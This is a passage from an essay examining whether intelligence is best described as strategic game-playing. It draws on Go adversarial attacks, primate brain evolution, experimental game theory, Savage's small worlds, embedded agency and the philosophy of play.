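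These results count against a strong form of the skill claim, in which practising one game improves general problem-solving ability. They are compatible with a weaker form, in which intelligence is the ability to learn many different games. An agent skilled only at chess would score very low under Legg and Hutter's formula. AlphaZero also fits the weaker form, since its learning method worked for Go, chess and shogi, but it had to train separately for each game.

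Skill can even fail to carry over to unusual positions in the same game. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs can beat the new program. In its most successful attack, it lets KataGo form a ring of stones and gradually surrounds the ring, and KataGo doesn't respond to the danger until it is too late. Strong human players can learn this attack and use it without a computer's help.

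More training has not solved the problem. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: training on positions from such attacks, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different kind of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. KataGo's skill therefore depends partly on meeting the kinds of positions that arise when both players try to play Go well.

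The attacks on KataGo don't support the explanation claim, although they show that a player can beat a much stronger opponent by studying it. Wang and colleagues trained their attacker against a copy of KataGo that didn't change in response, so the attacker faced a parametric choice, like learning how slippery the ice is. It exploited a fixed weakness, and neither program had to work out what the other expected it to do.

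## Do people and animals behave as strategists?

To test the explanation claim, that strategic reasoning explains intelligent behaviour, we need to know how people and animals make choices. Some researchers argue that animals evolved intelligence by dealing with each other. Others ask people to play simple games and compare their choices with the choices that different kinds of reasoning would lead to.

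### Allies, rivals and fruit

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey suggested in 1976 that primates need their intelligence mainly for living with other members of their species. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten developed the idea in their 1988 book *Machiavellian Intelligence*, and the anthropologist Robin Dunbar proposed a version called the social brain hypothesis, in which complex social lives led to larger brains.

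Social problems might have an especially strong effect because they can start an arms race, as González-Forero and Gardner (2018) explain in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*. If some monkeys get better at deceiving others, natural selection favours those that can see through the deception, which in turn favours even better deceivers. By contrast, nuts don't get harder to crack when monkeys get better at cracking them.

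Dunbar's main evidence came from comparing primates. The neocortex, a part of the brain involved in memory and learning, was larger relative to the rest of the brain in species that lived in larger groups, but its relative size did not depend on how much fruit they ate.

A larger comparison gave the opposite result. *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017) used data on more than 140 species, while earlier studies had used at most 43. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, DeCasien writes that she had noticed two studies that both claimed to support the social brain hypothesis, though one found the largest brains in monogamous species and the other in species where both sexes have several mates. In the larger sample, body size and diet explained differences in brain size, but mating system and group size did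 not. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters.

Fruit provides more energy for a large brain than leaves do, but it is harder to find. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *What Really Made Primate Brains So Big?*, fruit-eating spider monkeys have to search an area more than 25 times as large as leaf-eating howler monkeys do, and have brains over twice the size.

Dunbar replied that diet constrains brain size, whereas social life is a cause. A better diet can support a larger brain, but it doesn't explain why a monkey would have one. Dunbar and Shultz (2017) apply this distinction to the whole debate in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that the cause was social, because the reason for a larger brain could be remembering where fruit is and when it ripens. Dunbar also objected that DeCasien and her co-authors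 should have measured the neocortex instead of the whole brain.

Choices like this can determine the result. *Whatever you want* (Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind, 2019) tested every combination of six common explanations for primate brain size, and the conclusion about what drove brain evolution depended on which ones were included. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (Shultz and Dunbar, 2022) reviewed 44 published analyses. Social life was consistently associated with absolute brain size and with the neocortex, while diet was associated with brain size relative to the body, so researchers favouring social explanations and those favouring diet had partly been explaining different measurements.

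In *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (2022), Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues allowed for the time a species needs to adapt after its diet or social life changes. Body mass alone explains about 80% of the variation in brain size among primates. Diet, mating system and group size together explained about a third of the rest. Species with more complex mating systems tended to have larger brains, but those living in larger groups tended to have slightly smaller ones. The researchers also think that leaf-eaters' brains may have shrunk to save energy for digestion, in which case eating fruit need not have made any primate's brain grow.

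Large brains can evolve without much social life. Octopuses and most of their relatives live largely alone, and many die after breeding once. In *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026) compared 79 species and found larger brains in those living in shallow water or on the sea floor, but no link between brain size and measures of sociality. But they also cite a review that found a positive relationship between sociality and cognition overall, though most of its evidence came from mammals and birds. *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* reports support for the social brain hypothesis within a single species of wild fish.

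Brain size is also only a rough guide to strategic ability, because a monkey in a large group might need more memory just to recognise everyone. Evidence about "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others see, know or want, is more relevant. *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* compared macaque species with different social lives and found that they differed in temperament but not in theory of mind.

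### Sixty per cent against nature

Comparisons between living species can't easily explain why human brains became so much larger than those of other primates. González-Forero and Gardner therefore built a mathematical model of a female who gets energy by solving four types of problem. Her skill depends on her brain, which takes energy to grow and maintain. Natural selection determines how she divides her energy between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body as she grows up.

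The researchers varied the mixture of problems and looked for the one that produced adults with human-sized brains and bodies:

| Type of problem | Example | Share in the best fit for humans |
|---|---|---|
| One individual against nature | Foraging alone | 60% |
| Two individuals against nature | Foraging together | 30% |
| One pair against another pair | Outwitting another group for food | 10% |
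| One individual against another | Outwitting a rival for food | About 0% |

With this mixture, the adult brain weighs about 1.28 kg, close to the real average of 1.31 kg for women.

These are shares of the problems, not of the growth in brain size. In this scenario, cooperation did not cause 30% of the growth, because social problems make the brain smaller. An individual who cooperates can rely on her partner's skill instead of developing her own.

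Competition doesn't have the effect the arms-race argument predicts either. In some versions of the model, competition between individuals produces larger brains, but the bodies are too small to be human. McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, explains that rivals become more skilled too, so extra skill brings little extra energy, whereas food in nature doesn't become harder to find in response. If competition is too frequent, a large brain no longer brings in enough energy to justify growing it, and the individual reproduces early instead.

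The model produces human-sized brains only if young individuals keep benefiting from learning as they become more skilled. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could make this possible, since children can learn skills that others have already worked out. Other people would then have influenced brain evolution more as teachers than as opponents. McElreath points out that this is speculative because the model doesn't include culture. He adds that some of the model's predictions are sensitive to details, and that the model has no clear implications for other species.

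The percentages are also less certain than they look. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) explain in *Why did the human brain size evolve?* that the researchers chose the percentages to fit adult brain and body sizes, and say they know of few data that could test these values. We have no independent record of how our ancestors divided their time between these problems.

González-Forero has since extended the model to follow evolution step by step. In *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, more ecological problems and better returns from learning still make brains grow. But natural selection in this version favours traits that increase fertility, not large brains directly. Brain size changes with those traits because the same developmental process links them.

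The evidence on origins therefore counts against a purely social explanation but doesn't establish a purely ecological one. It also can't show how people think now, because an ability to plan that evolved for finding fruit could still be useful for bluffing. For that, we have to look at the choices people make.

### Two-thirds of the average

In the guessing game, each player chooses a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average. Repeated reasoning leads to a single answer:

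1. The average can't be more than 100, so the target can't be more than about 66.7. Nobody has a good reason to choose a higher number.
2. If everyone realises this, the average can't be more than 66.7, so the target can't be more than 44.4.
3. If everyone realises that too, the limit falls to 29.6, and so on.

After *n* steps, the highest reasonable number is 100 × (2/3)ⁿ, which is below 1 after 12 steps. Only 0 is never ruled out. Everyone choosing 0 is also an equilibrium, because if everyone else chooses 0, nobody can do better by choosing another number.

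People rarely choose 0 the first time they play. In an experiment the economist Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, students chose about 37 on average, and many chose numbers near 33 or 22. Two-thirds of 37 is about 25, so a student who had worked out the equilibrium and chosen 0 would have lost. To win, a player has to predict how far the others will reason and go slightly further.

Level-*k* models explain these numbers with the assumption that people reason for only a few steps. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others and may choose at random, which gives an average of 50. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0, and chooses two-thirds of 50, or about 33. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1, and chooses two-thirds of 33, or about 22. A level-3 player chooses about 15.

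The difference between levels 1 and 2 matters for the explanation claim because strategic reasoning begins at level 2, where a player considers how someone else will reason. A level-1 player treats other people's choices as random, so her own choice is parametric even though she is in a strategic game. The cluster of choices near 22 suggests that some people reason strategically, and the shortage of choices near 0 suggests that few take this reasoning very far or expect others to.

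### Ninety thousand choices

The guessing game is a single, unusual game. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) collected 93,460 choices from 4,673 people for *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*. Each person played 20 different games, each against a new opponent, and saw no results until the end. The study used 1,208 games, or 2,416 counting each player's side separately, and every game had two players with two options each.

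Here is an example of such a game, with your payoff first in each cell:

| Your choice | Opponent chooses C | Opponent chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 10 | 10, 20 |
| B | 20, 10 | 20, 30 |

If you are at level 1, you expect C and D to be equally likely. A is then worth 25 on average and B is worth 20, so you choose A. If you are at level 2, you notice that D always gives your opponent more than C does, so you expect D and choose B, which is also your equilibrium choice.

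People also make mistakes, especially when two options seem almost equally good. Zhu and colleagues model this with the rule MEG uses for a single decision, where each option's probability is proportional to exp(η × its expected utility). Their η corresponds to MEG's β, so a higher η means fewer mistakes. In the example, A is worth 5 more than B to a level-1 player if we ignore dislike of risk. If η is 0.2, she chooses A 73% of the time. If a more confusing game lowers η to 0.05, she chooses A only 56% of the time.

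To compare theories, the researchers trained a neural network to predict how often people would choose each option. They gave each theory a "completeness" score, where 0% means it predicts no better than random guessing and 100% means it predicts as well as the network.

| Theory | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Everyone plays an equilibrium | 24% |
| Level 1, with mistakes and dislike of risk | 82% |
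| Level 2, with a rate of mistakes that varies between games | 96% |
| Levels and mistakes both vary between games | 97% |

The equilibrium theory predicts behaviour poorly, so people do not generally behave like game theory's ideal players. Much of their behaviour fits a simple model in which they assume the opponent chooses at random. We can't tell from the rise from 82% to 96% how much the second level of reasoning adds, because the 96% model also allows mistakes to vary between games. Zhu and colleagues found that differences in how well people chose their own best response mattered more than differences in how well they predicted the opponent.

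People made more mistakes in games that were harder to work out, for example because the equilibrium took more steps of reasoning or the options involved difficult trade-offs. The researchers combined such features into a complexity index and tested it on 500 new games with about 1,000 new participants. People took longer over the more complex games and were less sure of their choices, but the correlations were modest, at 0.23 and 0.24.

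The study included only games with at least one equilibrium in which nobody randomises, which excludes matching pennies and similar games where a player needs to be unpredictable. It also measured only people's first attempts. Experienced players might reason further, or they might learn what works without reasoning about their opponents. Accurate predictions don't prove that people follow the steps in the model, since the neural network predicted best without having those steps built in.

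### Traders who choose at random

In a double auction, buyers announce bids and sellers announce asking prices, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an asking price. Economists measure the market's efficiency as the traders' total gains divided by the largest total possible. Human traders often do well by this measure, but that may not show that they are good strategists.

Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced the people with "zero-intelligence" programs that bid and asked at random, except that no buyer could pay more than the item was worth to it and no seller could accept less than the item cost it. Efficiency was still close to 100%. Gode and Sunder concluded that this efficiency comes largely from the structure of the auction and doesn't depend on the traders' motivation, intelligence or learning.

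A small example shows how this can happen. Ann values an item at £10 and Ben values one at £6. Supplying one costs Carl £4 and Dora £8. The best result is for Ann to buy from Carl, for a total gain of £6. The constraint then prevents Ben from buying from Dora, because her cost is more than the £6 he can pay. If Ben buys from Carl first, Ann can still buy from Dora, and the total gain is £4, or 67% of the maximum. Random bidding also favours the better result, because Ann bids anywhere up to £10 and Ben only up to £6, so her bid is higher 70% of the time.

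Critics have objected that the constraint accounts for too much of the result, because it builds some good sense into the program. Auction rules don't normally stop a buyer from paying more than an item is worth to her. She avoids doing so because she doesn't want to lose money.

They also dispute Gode and Sunder's claim that prices move towards the equilibrium price. Efficiency doesn't depend on whether they do, because Ann and Carl gain £6 between them whether the price is £4.50 or £9.50. But the price greatly affects each one's share, so a real trader who wanted a better price would have reason to think about what the other would accept.

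*Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* reproduced the original results but found that they depend crucially on a previously unnoticed detail of the auction's rules. This weakens the idea that double auctions in general work without intelligent traders, though it supports the point that rules can have a large effect. In *Double Auction Dynamics*, Gode and Sunder (2003) used random traders to study price limits that should have no effect in equilibrium but do affect human traders in the laboratory. The random traders reproduced many of these effects, but not all.

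### Equilibrium without strategists

The random traders show that a market can be efficient without strategic traders. They don't show that human traders never think strategically, because very different individuals can produce the same group result. Similarly, inherited strategies can bring a population to an equilibrium that none of its members has worked out.

The guessing game can reach its equilibrium in this way too. Suppose people play repeatedly, each time choosing two-thirds of the previous round's average. If the first average is 37, the next ones are about 25, 16, 11 and 7, approaching 0. Nagel's students also chose lower numbers as they played more rounds. A simple rule about the last result is enough to produce these low numbers, so someone who saw only the later rounds might wrongly think the players had worked through the whole chain of reasoning.

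We could distinguish the two by changing what a player knows about the others. After the average has fallen to 11, we could replace everyone except one player with people who have never seen the game, and tell her so. She will choose about 7 if she just follows the last average, but something closer to 25 if she thinks about how newcomers reason, because she will expect their numbers to be much higher.

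## What does describing intelligence as a game leave out?

In the guessing game, the experimenter settled the options, the possible results and the goal before anyone chose a number. In most of life, nobody does this for us. A woman who loses her job has to work out what she could do next, what each option might lead to and what she wants, and she may change her mind about what she wants while she is deciding.

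Intelligence seems to include setting up a problem, whereas a game starts with the problem already set up. A bigger game could include that step too, so the question is how much we would learn from describing intelligence that way.

### Breaking the sixth egg

Decision theory, like game theory, starts from a complete list of options, states of the world and outcomes. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, illustrates this with an omelette. Someone has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and you have to decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten:

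| Option | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, and five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, and one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

You may not know whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelette. Savage handles this by listing four states instead of two, combining whether the egg is good or rotten with whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelette. You may also wonder what you would eat if the omelette failed. He then replaces "break it into the bowl" with several fuller plans, such as breaking it into the bowl and having toast if that goes wrong. You can add anything else the table leaves out by making the table bigger.

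Bigger tables soon become unmanageable. Ten yes-or-no questions give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. If you learn all ten answers before choosing between two actions, you have 2¹⁰²⁴ possible plans, a 309-digit number. Taken to its limit, the method would mean choosing one plan for the rest of your life, covering everything that might happen. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous", and adds that people can't even plan a picnic or play chess this way.

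He therefore applies his theory only to "small worlds", simplified problems with manageable lists. In one example, Jones can buy a sedan, buy a convertible or keep his thousand dollars. The simple version of his problem has three certain results. But Jones will enjoy the convertible much more if he gets a long holiday somewhere warm, and he would regret buying either car if someone in his family fell ill. Each result in the small world is therefore a gamble that Jones treats as a certainty.

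Savage can't give general criteria for choosing a small world, and suspects that the choice depends on judgement and experience. In *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds*, the economist Binmore (2007) describes a small world as one in which you can always look before you leap, and a large world as one with some bridges that you can't cross until you come to them. He accepts that Savage's kind of decision theory is restricted to small worlds, and argues that we need to look beyond it for a general account of rational choice.

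A formal game lists its moves and results, so it is a small world in that respect. This is true of chess even though nobody can work through the whole list. A chess player still knows that nothing off the board will change what her moves do.

### Which facts are relevant?

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that a central difference between games and the rest of life is that a game's rules determine which facts matter. In chess, the weight of the pieces and the temperature of the room never affect whether a move is legal. In betting on a horse race, no rule limits the relevant facts to the horse's age, past results and jockey. The horse may be allergic to a plant near the track, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner, and either fact could decide the race.

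A rule for when to consider allergies would have to describe the circumstances in which it applies, such as the plant being in flower, and we would need another rule for when to check for those circumstances. Dreyfus argued that rules alone never end this regress. People avoid it because their needs, bodies and experience already make some facts stand out.

Dreyfus's argument works best against programs that follow handwritten rules, which were common in 1972. A program can learn from examples which facts tend to matter, without anyone stating a rule. This weakens his case against computers more than his contrast between intelligent behaviour and games, because a program that has learned to take the jockey's quarrels into account is selecting what belongs in the problem, which a chess program never has to do.

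Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, asks where decision problems come from. Roy (2005), in *What does Game Theory have to do with Plans?*, develops Bratman's answer with the example of a couple deciding how to spend an evening. A game theorist would give each of them two options, football or a concert. But they could also stay at home, visit a relative or buy groceries, and they could go to the concert by tram or bike, in a blue or red shirt, early or late.

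Their plans make the problem small enough to solve. An intention to go out rules out staying at home, and it also lets them group options that differ only in detail. Two kinds of transport, two shirts and two arrival times give eight ways of going to each of the two events, but the couple can treat these sixteen options as two.

Roy argues that an ideal agent would have no use for such plans. With unlimited memory and computing power, it could choose a complete strategy at the start, so its plans would just be strategies in game theory's sense. People need incomplete plans because they can't calculate everything in advance. Roy thinks that once people have simplified a problem, they try to choose the best remaining option, much as game theory describes.

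If so, game theory describes only part of a good decision. Two people could each choose the best option they considered, but one could do much worse because she had ruled out a better one too early. Roy suggests we could judge ways of simplifying problems by the quality of the decisions they lead to.

He also recognises that if people had to examine every option before ruling any out, they would need the long list that plans are meant to spare them. He suggests that they may do some of the filtering unconsciously or by reflex. That may well be true, but it does not answer Dreyfus's question about how they recognise what is relevant.

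### When the rook moves like a king

*Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski, 2024) proposes changing games so that players can't rely on a fixed list. "Knightian" refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known probabilities from uncertainty that nobody can express as a probability.

In a game of Knightian uncertainty, the available actions, their effects, the rewards and what the player can observe may all change abruptly at any point. The player doesn't know which game comes next, or which games are possible. For example, if the rook started to move like a king halfway through a game of chess, much of what a program had learned about the value of positions would be out of date.

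Samothrakis and his co-authors propose a test with two levels, though they tested no agents. An agent trained on ordinary chess would first face variants with random starting positions, boards of other sizes or new pieces, and then play poker or backgammon. It would see only five to ten demonstrations of each new game and would get no model of the rules, so it couldn't search ahead.

ARC-AGI-3 tests part of this ability, and the recent rise in scores suggests that leading models can now learn many unfamiliar games without instructions. If the rules suddenly change, the player also has to notice that what it knows no longer applies.

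However, someone has to write the new rules before the test begins. For the designers, this is an ordinary game with a long list of possible changes that the player hasn't seen. If the changes had no pattern or limit, nothing the player had learned would help predict what came next, and no way of playing would be reliably better than another.

### A larger game

Game theorists can represent such a player in the same way, by writing a larger game in which some players don't know all the moves. Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo do this in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*. They describe the game as each player sees it at each stage, and prove that every such game has a generalised form of equilibrium.

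Suppose the fugitive at the river has found a boat under the trees that would get him across alive 95% of the time, and the pursuer hasn't thought of boats. She is playing the game with three bridges, in which he would survive about 60% of the time, but he is playing a game with four crossings, so he takes the boat. The larger game predicts both choices. It can also represent a pursuer who suspects he has a way across that she hasn't thought of, though she can't guard it without knowing what it is.

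This prediction depends on the modeller knowing about the boat. If the fugitive invents a way across that no one has ever thought of, the modeller can add it only afterwards. According to an essay from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, people are good at stepping outside a frame that others have set for them, so game theory is unlikely to supply reliable general principles for designing institutions.

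Larger games can also allow too many results. If two people play the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly and know how many rounds there will be, backward induction implies that they should defect in every one. Yet people often cooperate in such games. One way to account for this is to assume that the game never ends, so players can always punish a defection later.

Patient players can then cooperate in every round, but many other patterns of play are also equilibria. Both players can always defect, or one can defect in every second round while the other always cooperates. The exploited player gets 3 in one round and 0 in the next, an average of 1.5. He would get only 1 a round if both always defected, so he has no reason to stop cooperating. The INET essay objects that a theory predicts nothing if it allows almost any outcome.

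The representation claim, that we can write any goal-directed process as a game, still holds because we can add any surprise to the game once it has happened. But a game that we extend after every surprise has the same fault as the utility function that rewards a system for whatever it did. To predict behaviour, we have to list the extra moves beforehand and have some reason to expect one equilibrium over the others. According to the essay, game theory is better at supplying concepts for explaining particular cases than at predicting behaviour, because explanation requires less certainty in advance.

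### Alexei and Emmy

Chess players are separate from the board and pieces, and no legal move can change how they think. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that many of our best theories of rational agents assume a similar separation between the agent and its environment.

"Embedded Agency" explains the problem with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game, which he sees only through a screen and affects only through a controller. He never has to think about himself, and he is clever enough to hold the whole game in his head, so once he knows which game it is, he can work out what every sequence of buttons would do.

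Emmy is inside the world she is trying to change. This makes her position different in four ways:

- She has no fixed set of inputs and outputs. If the world contains an exact copy of her, for example, it is unclear whether she controls one body or two.
- She is smaller than her world and can't hold a complete model of it. If her memory has 100 bits and her world has 1,000, each state of her memory has to stand for 2⁹⁰⁰ states of the world on average.
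- She can reason about herself and try to improve herself, but she may change her goals by mistake.
- Her parts are made of the same material as everything else. Other things can damage or alter them, and parts of her may start to work against each other.

AIXI, the ideal agent, is like Alexei, the video game player in "Embedded Agency", because it is outside its environment. It considers only environments that a computer could simulate. No computer could run AIXI itself, so it can't be part of any of them.

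A human chess player is like Emmy in many ways. He gets tired, and his opponent may unsettle him. The INET essay notes that the world's best players put much of their effort into preparing themselves psychologically and undermining their opponents. A model of chess that contains only the board and the legal moves leaves out both fatigue and psychology.

### Five dollars or ten

Choice is also harder to define when the agent is part of the environment. To pick the best option, the agent has to work out what would happen if it took each one. But if it can predict its own behaviour, it may already know that it won't take some of them.

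Suppose an agent can take five dollars or ten and wants as much money as possible. If it is certain that it won't take the ten, it can't use the usual formula for conditional probability to predict what would happen if it did, because the formula would divide 0 by 0. The agent could avoid this by never being certain, for example by choosing at random one time in a thousand. But if it only takes the ten because of a malfunction, it may learn about the effects of malfunctions instead of the effects of choosing the ten.

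Demski and Garrabrant give a stranger version. The agent can read its own program and searches for a proof about what each choice leads to. If it finds a proof that five pays more than ten, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. Consider the sentence "if the agent takes five it gets five, and if it takes ten it gets nothing":

1. Suppose there is a proof of this sentence. The agent finds it, if it searches for long enough, and takes the five.
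2. The first part of the sentence is then true, because the agent takes five and gets five.
3. The second part is also true in formal logic, where an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false. The agent doesn't take ten.
4. So a proof of the sentence would make the sentence true. According to Löb's theorem, a result in logic, if we can prove this about a sentence, we can prove the sentence itself.

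The proof therefore exists, so an agent that searches long enough finds it and takes the five dollars. The agent has made no logical mistake, and thinking longer won't help.

The example shows that one natural way of formalising embedded agents' reasoning fails. It doesn't show that such agents must choose badly, since people offered the same choice take the ten. A Go program avoids the difficulty because it examines moves on a board that doesn't contain the program. Game theory can therefore describe an embedded agent well when the agent's effects on itself are small enough to ignore.

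*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) is a more ambitious reply that brings self-prediction into the theory of interacting agents. Its agents predict their own actions as well as what they will observe, and so treat themselves as an uncertain part of the world. Idealised agents can form consistent predictions of each other and reason about each other's reasoning without limit. But they start from a Solomonoff prior, which gives some weight to every possibility a computer could simulate. No computer can calculate this prior exactly, so Emmy still doesn't know how to make such predictions with a limited memory.

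We can also represent some changes to an agent by treating it as more than one player. In Homer's story, Ulysses knows that the Sirens' song will make him want to steer towards them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. This is a game between Ulysses now and Ulysses later, whose payoffs differ. We can specify those payoffs because he knows how the song will affect him. Someone deciding whether to have a child may be much less sure what she will want afterwards. An agent that builds a more intelligent successor has a similar problem, since it has to trust a player whose reasoning it can't fully predict.

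### Wanting to win for one evening

A game usually sets a goal for its players. In *Games*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes this goal from a player's purpose, which is the reason for playing. A professional poker player's goal is to win, but the purpose may be to earn money. People playing charades at a party try to win in order to have fun, so someone who wins by making everyone else miserable has achieved the goal but not the purpose.

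Nguyen calls the second kind of play striving play. In it, we take up an end because we want the struggle to reach it, which reverses the ordinary practice of choosing means because we want an end. Suits described players who accept unnecessary obstacles for the sake of the activity, and Nguyen emphasises that they often adopt the end for the same reason. People playing a board game can care intensely about collecting one colour of token for an hour, then stop caring when they put the board away. Nguyen describes this as taking on a temporary agency, with its own goals and abilities.

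An observer's conclusions about someone's goals can depend on which behaviour they see. Suppose a woman plays a board game every week with a friend who is about as good as she is. During each game she does everything the rules allow to win. Between games she refuses to read a strategy guide, because she would then win too easily and neither of them would enjoy it. Measuring her maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) during the games would give strong evidence that she wants to win, but her refusal to read the guide shows that she isn't trying to win as often as possible.

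We could model her with a larger decision problem, in which her utility is the pleasure of a close contest and one of her choices is which goal to adopt for the evening. Her best choice is to adopt the goal of winning, even if winning itself adds nothing to her utility. This suggests that decision theory can account for striving play. But the game then explains less of what she does, because her reason for playing is outside it.

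Nguyen also warns against expecting the rest of life to have the clear values of games. Points show exactly who is ahead in a game, but health, friendship and understanding have no such score. A man who wants to be healthier may buy a step counter, begin to care about the number itself, and walk on an injured foot to reach 10,000. Nguyen calls it value capture when a simple measure replaces the richer value it was meant to serve. The man's behaviour now fits a simple utility function much better than before, but that doesn't mean he is pursuing his purpose more intelligently.

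### Searching for something new

Even when the goal is clear, aiming straight for it may not be the best way to reach it. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested this in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) using simulated robots in a maze, each controlled by a small neural network. In every round, a program copied the more successful networks with random changes, as in natural selection. The researchers compared two ways of deciding which networks to copy.

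One search method favoured robots that finished close to the goal. The other, novelty search, ignored the goal and favoured robots that finished far from both the current positions of other robots and a record of earlier ones. In the harder maze, searching for the goal produced a successful robot in 3 of 40 runs, while novelty search did so in 39.

This happened because some dead ends were close to the goal. Suppose a robot stops in a dead end 2 metres from the goal, while the correct route first leads 10 metres away. The first method favours the robot in the dead end, and its descendants get stuck there too. Under novelty search, stopping in the dead end scores well the first time but badly after many robots have done it, so robots that go somewhere else have more descendants.

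Novelty is arguably itself an objective, since novelty search gives each robot a score and favours the highest. But the score doesn't define a place to reach, because the same position can score highly in one round and badly in a later one. A reward that depends on the history can still represent it, as it could Gareth Wild's plan to park in every space, so the experiment doesn't refute the idea that a goal can be a score. It does count against the idea that rewarding visible progress towards a goal is always the best way to achieve it.

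The researchers also hadn't removed the goal completely, since they used it to decide whether a run had succeeded and chose to measure novelty by the robot's final position. This choice suited a closed maze, which limits where a robot can finish. When they opened the outer wall so that robots could leave the maze, novelty search succeeded in just 5 of 100 runs and the search for the goal in 2 of 100, which isn't a significant difference. Searching for novelty helps when there are few enough kinds of new behaviour for the search to find a useful one.

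### Does a Go program play Go?

The game designer Frank Lantz argued in 2024 that no existing AI, including Deep Blue and AlphaGo, could play a game. He compares them to a card with instructions for the best way to play blackjack. A person who follows the card is playing blackjack, but the card isn't, because it is a strategy. Players pick strategies, follow them and give them up.

Lantz doesn't think the dealer is playing either. The dealer has to follow fixed rules, and if she forgets one, the players can object that the game has gone wrong. The casino is playing, because it decides to offer blackjack, sets the stakes, watches the results and can stop.

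Lantz's main evidence is the attack on KataGo that even amateurs can learn. He argues that KataGo keeps losing in the same way because it can't see that it is losing, care about it and decide to do something else. Its developers can do all of this, so he regards them as closer to real players than the program. He expected them to fix this weakness easily, but later defences have not stopped newly trained attackers.

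KataGo's defeats have a simpler explanation. The program estimates its chance of winning as it plays, and the attack succeeds because those estimates are badly wrong when a ring of stones is in danger. A human player who cared deeply about winning would also lose if he couldn't see the threat. Lantz's explanation applies better to what happens between games, when a person would remember the last defeat and look for its cause.

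Lantz's conclusion depends on what "game" means. Two Go programs are in a strategic game if we give each a payoff for winning. Lantz needs a sense closer to Suits's, in which playing depends on the player's attitude to the activity. But it can't be exactly Suits's sense, because Lantz counts a casino as a player even though it offers blackjack for profit. His players can tell a game apart from other activities, care how it goes and decide whether to continue. His example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player ever, who has said he finds classical chess stressful and boring.

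By this standard, language models are harder to classify than Go programs. Unlike the blackjack card, a language model can distinguish blackjack from gin rummy. It can also say that it is losing and suggest a different game, but it is much less clear whether it cares about losing. Lantz doesn't rule out an AI that plays games in his sense, and he leaves open whether it would have to be conscious. He counts a small child who barely understands the rules as a player, but not KataGo, despite its skill.
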